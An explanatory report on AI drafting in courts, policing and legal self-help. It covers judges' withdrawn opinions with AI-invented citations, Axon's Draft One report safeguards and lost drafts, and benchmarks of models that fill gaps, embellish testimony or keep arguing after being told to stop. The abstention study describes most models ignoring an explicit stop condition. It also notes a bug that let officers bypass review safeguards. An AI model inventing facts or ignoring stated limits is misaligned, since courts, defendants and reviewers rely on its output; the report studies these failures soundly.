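A similar failure occurred in New Jersey, where Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion of 30 June 2025 in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*, after defence lawyers wrote to him about errors. The opinion contained invented quotations from court decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policy of his chambers. Like Wingate, he called the document "a draft that should have never been docketed". Both judges removed their documents from public view, but Neals withdrew the whole opinion, and a footnote in his final opinion acknowledges the earlier draft.

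Neals had told staff about his ban on generative AI only verbally, and has now put it in writing. Wingate described checks but no ban. Both approaches are compatible with the federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, that guidance permits experiments with AI and suggests that users consider whether to disclose them. A ban is simpler to state, but the New Jersey intern broke one, so a chambers that bans AI still needs the checks.

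### The appeal and the remedy

On 18 August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until the case ended. The state appealed the injunction in September. The invented parties and declarations were in the earlier order, so the appeals court had to consider how far they undermined the later one. At oral argument one judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

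On 22 October 2026, in No. 25-60496, the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back for a different judge to handle. Judge Jerry E. Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The two judges' reasons for reversing also included what they saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent.

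The majority also suggested that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the governing law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Whether or not that is true of the law, the invented facts can be explained without an agenda. A model drafting an order that blocks a law tends to write in the kind of evidence that such orders cite.

In a three-sentence concurrence, Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the opinion's last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and orders the reassignment. Her agreement made the remedy unanimous, but she did not join the criticism or the rest of the reasoning. She added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, in line with Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination.

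Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so. Under the first, the court considers whether the judge could set aside earlier views, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work it would duplicate. Under the second, the court considers whether an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both tests. It imposed no sanction on Wingate. Rule 11, which makes lawyers and unrepresented parties answer for the facts in their filings, does not apply to judges.

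The panel left the new judge to decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, with ten pages of instructions on how to read the law. The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers told the Associated Press that the blocked provisions would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused the request, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The plaintiffs had won their first order 15 months earlier, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they supplied any of its false facts.

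## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and many of the body cameras in use, sells Draft One to police departments as a faster way to write reports. Draft One works from the audio recorded by an officer's body camera, a much narrower source than the web, which the search tool behind the Mississippi order could draw on.

Many criminal cases begin with a police report. According to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a report can influence whether prosecutors charge someone, and officers who testify months or years later typically rely on it to get the details right. An officer can therefore repeat an invented detail under oath, believing it to be true.

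### How Draft One writes a report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes how an officer drafts a report. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software then prompts for details that may be missing, which the officer can type, dictate or skip. A language model writes the narrative from the transcript and these additions, without using the video images.

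Besides the audio, the record supplied to Draft One can include fields the officer has already filled in elsewhere in the report. An officer can also leave out the recording and have Draft One turn dictated notes into a report.

In its 2025 product card *Draft One*, Axon states that "creativity is turned off to prevent speculation or embellishment", so that each draft reflects only the evidence and the officer's narration. This presumably refers to a low temperature setting, which would not stop the model from inventing details here, just as it would not stop it from inventing the tenant's missing date. In its user guide, Axon tells officers not to assume that a draft is complete and accurate.

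Axon's other precaution is to tell the model to write an "[INSERT]" statement "whenever it believes details are needed but doesn't know what they are", such as a suspect's height or what a scene looked like. If an officer tries to submit a report that still contains one, the software shows an error message.

### What the bracket adds

Suppose an officer stops a car and nobody says its colour aloud. A model instructed not to invent anything might write "the officer approached the car". That is faithful to the audio, but a busy officer may not notice that the colour is missing because the sentence looks complete. If the model invents a colour despite the instruction and writes "the silver car", that looks complete too. With "the officer approached a [INSERT colour] car", the officer can see what is missing and has to address it before submitting the report.

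The software can enforce this because a bracket, unlike an invented colour, is easy for a program to find.

The model can bracket a missing detail for the officer to fill in only if it detects that the detail is missing. Suppose the transcript lacks ten details that a report needs, and the model brackets eight and invents two. The officer fills in the eight and may reasonably conclude that the software flagged every missing detail. The two inventions are then harder to catch than in a draft with no brackets, which the officer would have read with more suspicion.

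The software also cannot assess whether an answer is good. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the officer had to delete or edit each prompt to continue. Deleting a prompt is sometimes right, because not every report needs the colour of a car, but it is also the quickest way to get past the error message.

An officer who does fill the gap may do so from memory, perhaps hours later and with several other reports waiting. Draft One displays the recording and transcript beside the draft, but the officer doesn't have to play the video. Reading the draft may also have changed what the officer remembers. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and that an AI draft could have the same effect. A bracket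 worded as "the suspect's aggressive behaviour" would suggest an answer to the officer, which neutral wording avoids.

### Squirrels, minimum edits and a signature

Axon also lets departments test whether officers read their drafts. An optional setting inserts obvious errors, which the officer must remove before copying or submitting the report. One example in the March 2026 edition of Axon's guide is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The errors don't appear in the preview, only after the officer accepts the draft.

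Correcting a planted error, such as a squirrel, shows that someone read the page, which a signature alone does not. It doesn't show that anyone compared the page with the recording, because a squirrel stands out even to a reader who knows nothing about the incident. A wrong street name or car colour would be a better test. The software could still block the report until the officer corrected every planted error, since it would have a record of where it put them. The share that officers caught unprompted would also give a rough idea of how many of the model's own errors they catch. The risk is that an officer who corrects a false street name will still half remember it in court.

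Most agencies turn off the Draft One setting that inserts deliberate errors for officers to catch, according to Axon's chief executive in a report quoted by Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog...*. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, turned it on for a 90-day trial with six deputies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told the Park Record that the office considered the setting a necessity but that the time savings were less impressive with it on. He said the office had decided not to keep Draft One. In neighbouring Heber City, the setting was off, and the police chief had not known it existed.

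Departments can also require officers to change a minimum amount of text. This is a weaker check, since rewording a correct sentence presumably counts as much as correcting a false one.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement, which by default says that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection", and are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer who misremembers a car as silver can honestly sign a report that describes it as silver. Departments can change the wording of the statement. An officer can also copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before being prompted to sign.

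### The frog

Draft One may not have made the error it is best known for. In December 2025, FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that AI software had written that a Heber City officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Heber City was testing both Draft One and a rival called Code Four, and the story did not attribute the error to either. Later coverage, including VICE's *An AI-generated police report claimed a cop transformed into a frog*, attributed it to Draft One.

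The Park Record reported an earlier version of the story. In late October, before Heber City began its trial of the software, its police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a report in which an officer became a frog and a magic book granted wishes. Sever had heard about it from a son-in-law in the police department of West Jordan, another Utah city, and thought the film was something like *Harry Potter*.

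The story of a police report saying an officer had turned into a frog probably moved from West Jordan to Heber City, though it is possible that both departments had such a report within a couple of months. Nobody appears to have published the report. Sever claimed to have read it, so the sentence about the frog probably existed, but there is no good basis for blaming Heber City's officers or Draft One.

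This could plausibly happen with any product of this kind. A body camera's microphone picks up a television along with everyone in the room, and the transcript may not show which words came from the film. A model working from that transcript cannot identify the magic book as fiction. The model also appears to have made a separate mistake by attributing the transformation to the officer. A report saying only that someone at the scene spoke of turning into a frog would have been faithful to the transcript but still misleading.

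A body camera can pick up dialogue from a television, and the AI may include it in the police report as fact. Anyone would notice the error if the dialogue put a frog in the report. But if a character in a crime drama shouted, "He's got a gun," the report might say that a bystander warned of a gun, which would sound normal. Comparing the draft with the transcript would not reveal the error, because the transcript would contain the same words. Someone would have to play the recording or remember that the television was on.

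The transcript used to draft a report can contain errors. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, points out that speech recognition is a form of AI that can mishear unclear audio and sometimes makes things up, and that the model drafting the report then adds its own errors. Even a perfect transcript loses meaning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. A model might record that as agreement or as a confession.

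To improve the source material, Axon tells officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people say to them, because the camera records its wearer's voice most clearly. This should reduce transcription errors, but it also puts more of the officer's own account into the transcript. If an officer says that a driver is reaching for something, the transcript will support that claim in the report whether or not the driver moved. The model doesn't use the video, which might show otherwise.

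### The drafts that Axon did not keep

When a report contains a false statement, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer or the software wrote it. In July 2025 EFF concluded from public records and Axon's manuals that this was usually impossible to tell, because Draft One did not save its first draft. In departments that used another company's records system, the draft vanished when the officer closed the browser tab. One of Axon's product managers had told a round table that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

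The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Some departments could not list the reports that began as AI drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. EFF also found that a bug had let officers get around the review safeguards at least three times.

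Axon replied that Draft One mirrors the way police have long worked. In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, a spokesperson said that only the final, approved report has traditionally been saved and open to disclosure, and that officers remain fully responsible for it. Nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report typed in a word processor, but EFF answers that a Draft One report has two authors rather than one. That seems right, because deleting the AI draft removes the only evidence of what the software proposed and what the officer let through, not just a record of the officer's second thoughts.

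Keeping drafts was also technically feasible. A June 2025 Axon document about a data programme that departments could join describes comparing the generated report with the one the officer submitted (Axon, 2025).

That October, California became the first US state to require officers to disclose publicly when they use generative AI to draft a report, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under Senate Bill 524, the report must name the program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are "true and correct", according to the California Legislature's analysis. This is a stronger commitment than Axon's default wording about recollection. The department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it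 drew on. According to the legislation tracker ETO AGORA, the draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

EFF had warned that Draft One could not comply with such a law. Axon's 2026 guides list an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the tools for administrators, so the product can evidently now keep first drafts. According to the guides, though, Draft One does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the draft, only that the officer added something. So if a first draft mentions a silver car and the recording does not, a defence lawyer still can't tell whether the model invented that detail or the officer supplied it.

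### Trials of speed and quality

Axon has advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, expected some saving but considered that figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, tested whether Draft One saves officers time in a preregistered randomised trial with 85 participants from the patrol division of a medium-sized department. They compared when officers with and without Draft One started and filed their reports, and found no improvement in speed. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), citing a Forbes investigation, reports that the officers, in Manchester, New Hampshire, spent the time they might have saved removing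 irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding missing facts. Many still believed that Draft One had made them faster.

Later testimonials should therefore be read with caution. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (May 2026), Sever said that with AI, officers could finish a report that would otherwise take an hour in about ten minutes. Drafts may have improved since the Manchester trial and need fewer corrections. But an officer who finishes in ten minutes doesn't have time to replay a half-hour recording, and is mostly checking the draft against memory.

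Evidence on accuracy is thinner. In its own blind comparison, Axon (2024) found that experts rated Draft One's narratives significantly higher than officers' own for terminology and coherence. The experts also rated completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but not accuracy. Adams later co-wrote a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. According to the ACLU of Oregon, the officers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports.

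Those reviewers did rate accuracy, but a reviewer who was not at the scene and does not have the recording can judge only whether a report sounds accurate. Language models are good at writing text that sounds accurate. This also weakens Sever's assurance to the Park Record that supervisors would catch faulty reports. There is no count of the statements in each draft that the recording does not support, but the first drafts that California now requires departments to keep would let someone make one.

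*Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News San Diego, September 2026) described a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI for reports. Short-staffed departments in the state were still considering Draft One in October, according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, 2026). But Anchorage police ended a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved, EFF reports. By mid-2025, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, had stopped accepting any police narrative written with the help of AI.

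## Document templates combined with follow-up questions

Draft One relies on a language model to notice that a detail is missing. Older drafting software doesn't have to make that judgement, because a lawyer has listed the necessary details in advance. *Document Automation Architectures* (2023), a survey of the field, describes *document automation* as assembling documents from pre-defined templates. The user answers interview questions on screen. The program copies each answer into a slot in the template and includes or omits whole clauses according to rules the lawyer wrote.

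A template for the tenant's complaint might contain the sentence "On [date of notice], the tenant told the landlord about the leak." A rule could add a paragraph about written notice if the tenant sent a letter and leave it out if the tenant phoned. If the tenant doesn't know the date, the program can stop, leave the slot blank, or insert a sentence that the lawyer wrote for that situation. It cannot make up a date such as "12 January", because it can only reproduce what the lawyer or the tenant typed.

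The document can still contain false statements. The tenant may type the wrong date, and a template with the fixed words "notified the landlord in writing" will be wrong for every tenant who phoned instead. But a mistake in a template is the same every time, so someone can find it by testing and correct it once.

Document templates with follow-up questions have been available since the 1980s. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) reports that LawHelp Interactive, a free American service, has used them to deliver more than a million sets of documents in each of the last several years, mostly with the program HotDocs. They work much less well when a document needs an account of events, because a lawyer can't write slots for events that differ in every case. Halfway through LawHelp Interactive's questionnaire for a domestic violence order in Washington State, the user reaches an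 empty box that calls for a long account of what happened. The page offers some advice, but the user has to write the account alone.

### Fifteen flawed texts

Lauritsen and Westermann wanted to know whether a language model could help with that box by asking for whatever the user had left out. They first presented their experiment at a 2025 workshop. It used the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the temperature set to zero, in three scenarios:

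- a tenant's account of a problem in an apartment, for use in a claim against the landlord
- a contract for the sale of goods, which had to include a list of items such as the price and the date of sale
- an employment agreement with fixed wording and five slots, one of which decided whether to include a section on seminar days

For each scenario, the researchers wrote five short texts with deliberate flaws, mostly missing information. In the first step, they gave the model the requirements and a flawed text, and it returned questions for the user. They instructed it in the prompt to ask only for information that the requirements mentioned. The researchers then wrote answers, which the model used in the second step to produce a corrected document.

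| Scenario | Questions covered everything missing | Document complied with the instructions | Document free of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment problem | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sale contract | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment agreement | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Each row covers five documents, so 80% means four and 20% means one. The last column's apparent solution to the problem of invented facts depends on what Lauritsen and Westermann counted as a hallucination. They took what they call a "relatively generous view" and counted only entirely new facts. They did not count details "directly stemming from a fact", because they thought it might be useful for a model to draft argumentatively.

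### The computer and the car

In one of the apartment texts, the tenant wrote that a water leak had ruined their computer. The model's version described the computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and said the damage had caused financial loss and significant inconvenience. Lauritsen and Westermann acknowledge that this can be seen as an embellishment, but the document still counted as free of hallucinations.

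That may be acceptable in a letter asking a landlord for money, but a sworn statement needs a stricter test. Every factual assertion must come from the witness or be a legitimate inference from what the witness said. This passage only partly meets that test.

| Assertion in the model's text | Supported by "My computer was ruined"? |
|---|---|
| The leak damaged the computer | Yes, though "damaged" is weaker than "ruined" |
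| The computer was essential for personal activities | No |
| The computer was essential for professional activities | No |
| The damage caused financial loss | Probably, since a working computer is worth something to its owner |
| The damage caused significant inconvenience | No, although it is likely |

The claim about professional activities matters most, for the same reason as "needed for work" in the tenant's complaint. If the tenant used the computer only to watch films, the sworn evidence contains a false statement that the tenant never made, and the landlord's lawyer can point to it.

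The sale contract that the paper prints in full contains a second failure. The seller had written only that Reed Thomas was buying a car and would collect it on 20 December 2024. The model asked about the car, the price, the seller's name and liability for defects, but not about the date of sale. It then wrote that the sale would take place on 20 December. This is a misattribution, because the seller gave that date only for collection, and people often sell a car on one day and hand it over on another. Lauritsen and Westermann noticed the missing question, which is presumably why the sale contracts score 80% in the first column, but not the invented sale date that resulted.

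Under the stricter test, at least two of the 15 documents fail, so the overall result drops from 100% to at most 87%. The true figure is probably lower. Lauritsen and Westermann write that the model "did tend to elaborate" in the apartment texts, but they quote only one instance and give no count.

The experiment also did not test what the model would write in the hardest case, when a user answers "I don't remember," because the researchers answered the model's questions themselves. In the second step, they prompted the model for a document that matched the requirements but did not mention leaving gaps. If the requirements call for a date of sale and the only date available is the day of collection, such a prompt probably encourages the model to use the collection date as the date of sale.

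### Extra questions and altered wording

The model often asked for more information than the requirements called for, despite the instruction. Some of the extra questions were good. The requirements for the apartment text included whether the tenant had contacted the landlord, and the model also asked how the tenant had done so and whether the landlord had replied. Other questions wasted the user's time. Twice the model asked the tenant to correct or confirm spelling, which it could have fixed itself in the next step.

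The extra questions led to errors in the employment agreement. Under the template's fixed wording, the company employs the person "as of today", but the model generated a question about the start date and inserted the answer into that wording. It also generated a question about the number of seminar days, which the template already specified. In one document, it misapplied the rule for including or omitting the seminar section.

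These changes explain most of the 20% compliance score. The altered details came from the user's answers, so they aren't fabrications, but changing a start date can change when someone is entitled to be paid. HotDocs would have copied the sentence unchanged.

The model also added standard parts of documents that the requirements didn't call for. It gave the sale contracts an introduction and a space for signatures, which was harmless. It turned the apartment texts into complete letters with a greeting and "Sincerely", although the requirements described only part of a submission. Such additions are riskier when they state facts. Property damage claims often explain why the property mattered, so a model writing one is likely to include an explanation even if the user didn't give one.

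### Newer models still miss questions

GPT-4o is now an old model, and 15 texts are too few to establish an error rate. Newer models write better, but tests from 2026 suggest that identifying missing facts and asking for them remain difficult.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated consultations from 432 Chinese civil judgments. One version of each consultation included the facts central to the dispute, and the other left them out. Their pilot study suggests that people without legal training are more likely to omit important facts. When students read about a case and then described it from memory, those without legal training included 68% of the key details, compared with 87% for law students, although their accounts were nearly as long.

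The first task was to recognise whether an account was complete. Claude Opus 5 did best of ten models, scoring 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that weights complete and incomplete accounts equally. In the second task, the models had to ask a question even if they saw no gap. Claude Opus 5 again did best, but in 26% of cases it failed to ask even one relevant, answerable question in two attempts.

Detecting gaps and asking about them are partly separate skills. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, was better than all five open general-purpose models at detecting gaps, but worse than most of them at asking about what was missing. A system could therefore correctly flag a complaint as incomplete and then ask the tenant about the wrong thing.

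Follow-up questions that fail to recover the missing facts can be worse than no questions. Zhang and colleagues also had models predict the court's verdict. Claude Opus 5's agreement with the real verdicts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 without questions, 0.56 after questions that recovered the missing facts, and 0.39 after questions that didn't. One possible reason for the drop is that a longer conversation looks more complete, even if it has added nothing useful.

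*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview simulated clients in Chinese and American cases and then write a legal memo. The top model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.93 for keeping its memo's claims within what the consultation supported, but only 0.58 for asking the questions that legal experts considered necessary. Models tended to adopt a client's unverified version of events. They also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk, as someone nervous about a landlord may well be.

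The test closest to drafting is *LegalWorld*, by Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in which a model interviews a client and then writes the pleading. In the first court, six models scored between 0.46 and 0.80 for identifying the parties correctly. On appeal, where the earlier judgment already contained the names, they scored between 0.82 and 0.85. The scores don't separate omitted details from invented ones. An ordinary form collects names and addresses reliably, so there is little reason to have a model gather them through conversation.

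None of these tests measured how often a model invents a fact it failed to ask for. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2025 study of general prompts, which found that models silently assumed a value for omitted information 41.1% of the time.

A fixed list of required facts should help a model notice what the case file lacks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models on finding omissions in clinical notes. They did poorly, but did much better when they had to give a verdict on each fact in turn. For the tenant's complaint, that means asking "Does the file give the date the tenant told the landlord?" instead of "Is anything missing?" A template already contains such a list, because each slot corresponds to a fact that somebody decided the document needs.

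Asking is usually better than refusing when the user may know the answer. The tenant might find the date in a phone log, and the answer then becomes part of the supplied record. But the system must accept "I don't know" and leave a placeholder, because a user who is repeatedly asked for a date is likely to guess.

### Keeping some text away from the model

A fairly simple way to prevent changes like those in the employment agreements is to let the model write only part of the document. Westermann's *Dallma* (2024) presents a framework for this. A legal expert writes a template with fixed content and logical rules, and the software merges it with information from the user or a language model. Lauritsen and Westermann call this *semi-structured drafting* and write that it can guarantee the integrity of the protected text.

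The guarantee comes from how the software assembles the document. In the employment experiment, GPT-4o received the whole template and wrote out the full agreement, so the fixed wording stayed intact only if the model reproduced it correctly. In a semi-structured system, the program can copy the fixed wording itself and insert the model's text only where the template allows it, which prevents the model from changing "as of today."

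How far this prevents invented facts depends on whether the program or the model fills each slot. In the tenant's complaint, the program could copy the date of notice and the price of the laptop from the tenant's answers, and the model could write only the paragraph describing the leak. A false date could then come only from the tenant. But if the model fills the date slot, it can insert an invented date even though the template's wording is unchanged. The model could also embellish the paragraph about the leak, where it would describe the laptop. *A Demonstration of a Semi-Structured Legal Reasoning Framework* (2026) presents the approach as reducing the risk of hallucination, which is a fair description if it isn't taken to include the free text.

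### Whether the questions coach the witness

A tool that asks better questions may also teach people what to say. Lauritsen and Westermann expect critics to attack conversational help with factual declarations as the unauthorised practice of law, or as "coaching the witness". For counterarguments, they cite an earlier essay in *Unauthorized Help*, where Lauritsen (2024) argues that legal software is closer to a self-help book than to a lawyer, and that suppressing it would hurt people who have no other help. Lauritsen concedes that generative AI fits the comparison less well, because nobody writes its responses in advance.

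The essay answers only the first criticism. Even if everyone has a right to use such a tool, its questions could change what a witness remembers.

There is good evidence that misleading questions can create false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A chatbot that agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them produced false memories on 36.4% of the misleading points, compared with 10.8% among people who had not been questioned. The false memories were still there a week later.

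The researchers had planted the false details and told the chatbot to agree, so its 36.4% rate of false memories is not an estimate for a drafting tool that isn't set up to mislead. But the same questions in an ordinary online form produced false memories on 21.6% of the points, so a badly worded question in a traditional template can mislead a witness too.

Neutral questions can improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot that followed a British police protocol for brief first interviews. Mock witnesses used it ten minutes after an event. In a full interview a week later, they recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 38 for people who had given no early account, and did not make significantly more errors. Much of the benefit presumably came from recalling the event so soon. The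 tenant would be describing the leak months later, when the memory has faded and a suggestion may do more harm.

The wording of the tool's questions therefore matters most. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale used in interviewing children, from open questions to suggestive ones, which can be adapted to the example of the tenant's laptop.

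| Type of question | Example | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Tell me what happened when the ceiling leaked." | Use as much as possible |
| Open, following up a detail | "You mentioned a laptop. Tell me more about that." | Use often |
| Directive | "When did you buy the laptop?" | Use when open questions have not produced the detail |
| Offering options | "Did you use it for work?" | Limit |
| Suggestive | "You needed it for work, didn't you?" | Avoid |

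A drafting tool cannot stay at the top of this scale, because a complaint needs particular facts and the tenant may not know which ones. A lawyer would also have to ask about the date of notice. One advantage of the software over a lawyer's private conversation with a client is that it can keep every question and answer, so a judge could see whether "for work" came from the tenant or from the tool.

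The coaching objection is strongest against a different part of the design, where the user is asked to confirm a finished draft. Lauritsen and Westermann imagine a chat that uses "leading questions" to gather material, drafts the narrative, and then asks the user, "Does this seem accurate and complete?" If the draft says that the computer was essential for professional activities, that question is itself suggestive. The tenant has to reject a plausible, well-written and helpful sentence about their own life, and many people will simply say yes. Their approval would then make the embellishment look like their own evidence. The tool should ask what the tenant used the computer for before it writes anything about the subject.

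## A test of whether models stop when an argument has no factual basis

A follow-up question works when the user has the missing fact. But sometimes the facts of the case don't support the argument the user wants, and the model should then write no argument. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models that were told to stop in that situation. Most of them usually wrote the argument anyway.

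The experiment used American trade secret law, under which a company can sue someone for taking confidential information such as a recipe. Researchers in AI and law have long described these disputes with *factors*, standard patterns of fact that each tend to help one side. The experiment had 26 factors, such as "security measures", which helps the plaintiff, and "disclosure in a public forum", which helps the defendant. A list of factors leaves out most of what makes a real case difficult, but it lets a researcher identify and count exactly the facts a model has added.

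### An argument in three steps

Each model received a current case and two precedents (earlier decided cases), all written as lists of factors. Here is a small example from the paper:

| Case | Helps the plaintiff | Helps the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current case | Agreed not to disclose | Agreement not specific; waiver of confidentiality | Undecided |
| First precedent | Agreed not to disclose; bribed an employee | Information could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiff |
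| Second precedent | Bribed an employee; disclosures to outsiders restricted | Agreement not specific | Defendant |

The model then had to argue for both sides in turn:

1. The plaintiff cites the first precedent. Both cases involve a promise not to disclose, and the plaintiff won the earlier one.
2. The defendant answers that the first precedent also involved a bribe, which is absent here, and cites the second precedent, where the agreement was equally vague and the defendant won.
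3. The plaintiff replies that the second precedent lacked the promise not to disclose.

The first two steps each depend on a factor that the current case shares with a precedent. In another example, the current case has only "security measures" and "invasive techniques", and neither precedent has either factor. A model that follows its instructions should report that there are no shared factors and stop.

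In that second example, a good lawyer might still argue that because the plaintiff won the first precedent when both listed factors favoured the defendant, a plaintiff with two favourable factors should surely win too. That argument relies on a difference between the cases, and the instructions allowed only arguments from shared factors. The experiment therefore tests whether a model obeys a stated condition for stopping, not whether any argument is possible. A drafting system needs the same kind of condition, written down in advance.

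### The tests and the three measures

Each of the three tests used 30 computer-generated sets of cases. In the first, the precedents shared factors with the current case. In the second, an argument was also possible, but the precedents came in the opposite order and the model had to work out from the outcomes which one helped which side. In the third, the current case shared no factors with either precedent.

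The prompt's first instruction, marked "IMPORTANT", was that if there was no common factor, the model had to say so and "stop generating any argument". The prompt included an example of a complete argument but no example of a model stopping, which may have encouraged the models to continue. The researchers set the temperature to zero.

A further model, GPT-4.1, read each argument and listed the factors that it assigned to each case. The researchers report that spot checks showed high accuracy, but give no figure. A program compared the lists with the originals to produce three scores:

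hallucination accuracy = (1 − invented factors ÷ supplied factors) × 100%

factor use = (supplied factors mentioned for the right case ÷ supplied factors) × 100%

abstention ratio = (correct abstentions ÷ sets that required abstention) × 100%

A factor counts as invented if the argument attributes it to a case whose list doesn't contain it. The first score therefore counts misattributed factors as well as fabricated ones.

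The cases in the tests were longer than the examples above, with about 12 factors each, or 36 in a set. Suppose an argument mentions 27 of the 36 correctly and invents two. Its factor use is 27 ÷ 36, or 75%, and its hallucination accuracy is

(1 − 2 ÷ 36) × 100% = 94.4%

The 94.4% score sounds better than it is because the formula divides by the number of facts supplied, not the number stated. The score therefore overstates accuracy more when a model leaves out more facts. An argument that mentions only ten factors and gets two wrong also scores 94.4%, although a fifth of its factual statements are false.

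### What the eight models did

| Model | Hallucination accuracy, tests 1 and 2 | Factor use, tests 1 and 2 | Hallucination accuracy, test 3 | Abstained in test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6%, 97.4% | 85%, 77% | 99.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 91.7%, 90.8% | 61%, 53% | 90.1% | 17 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0%, 98.2% | 54%, 51% | 94.4% | 15 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4%, 90.3% | 73%, 70% | 88.9% | 7 of 30 |
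| Llama 3 70B | 96.4%, 97.8% | 78%, 75% | 91.6% | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0%, 96.8% | 42%, 50% | 88.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5%, 97.2% | 69%, 64% | 86.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4%, 93.5% | 65%, 61% | 84.9% | 0 of 30 |

Every model scored above 90% for hallucination accuracy in both workable tests. Factor use was much lower, ranging from 42% to 85%. GPT-4o-mini invented little in those tests but left out at least half of the supplied facts. In a brief, the omitted facts might include the client's best point or the unfavorable fact that the opponent will raise first.

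Abstention varied most. Three models never stopped, while GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 sets (86.67%). With so few sets, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The zeros are uncertain too, since a model that abstained one time in ten would still score 0 of 30 about 4% of the time. The experiment clearly separates GPT-4o from the lowest-scoring models, but it doesn't establish that Qwen, which stopped in 17 sets, abstains more often than Maverick, which stopped in 15.

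A model could get a perfect abstention ratio by refusing everything, and the researchers didn't report how often models refused when they should have argued. But an outright refusal uses none of the supplied factors, so GPT-4o, which averaged 85% for factor use in the first test, can't have refused more than about 15% of those sets.

This task didn't need a language model's judgement. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether two lists share an item and be right every time. A system that ran this check before calling the model would have abstained in all 30 sets. Real case files don't arrive as lists, but where a drafting system does hold facts in that form, it makes sense to let a program decide whether to call the model.

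### True facts in an argument that should not exist

In one of the four sets where GPT-4o failed to stop, it correctly wrote that "invasive techniques" and "deception" were present in the current case and supported the plaintiff. Zhang and colleagues checked the rest of the output and found that every factor in it came from the supplied cases. The argument was still worthless because the current case had nothing in common with the precedents.

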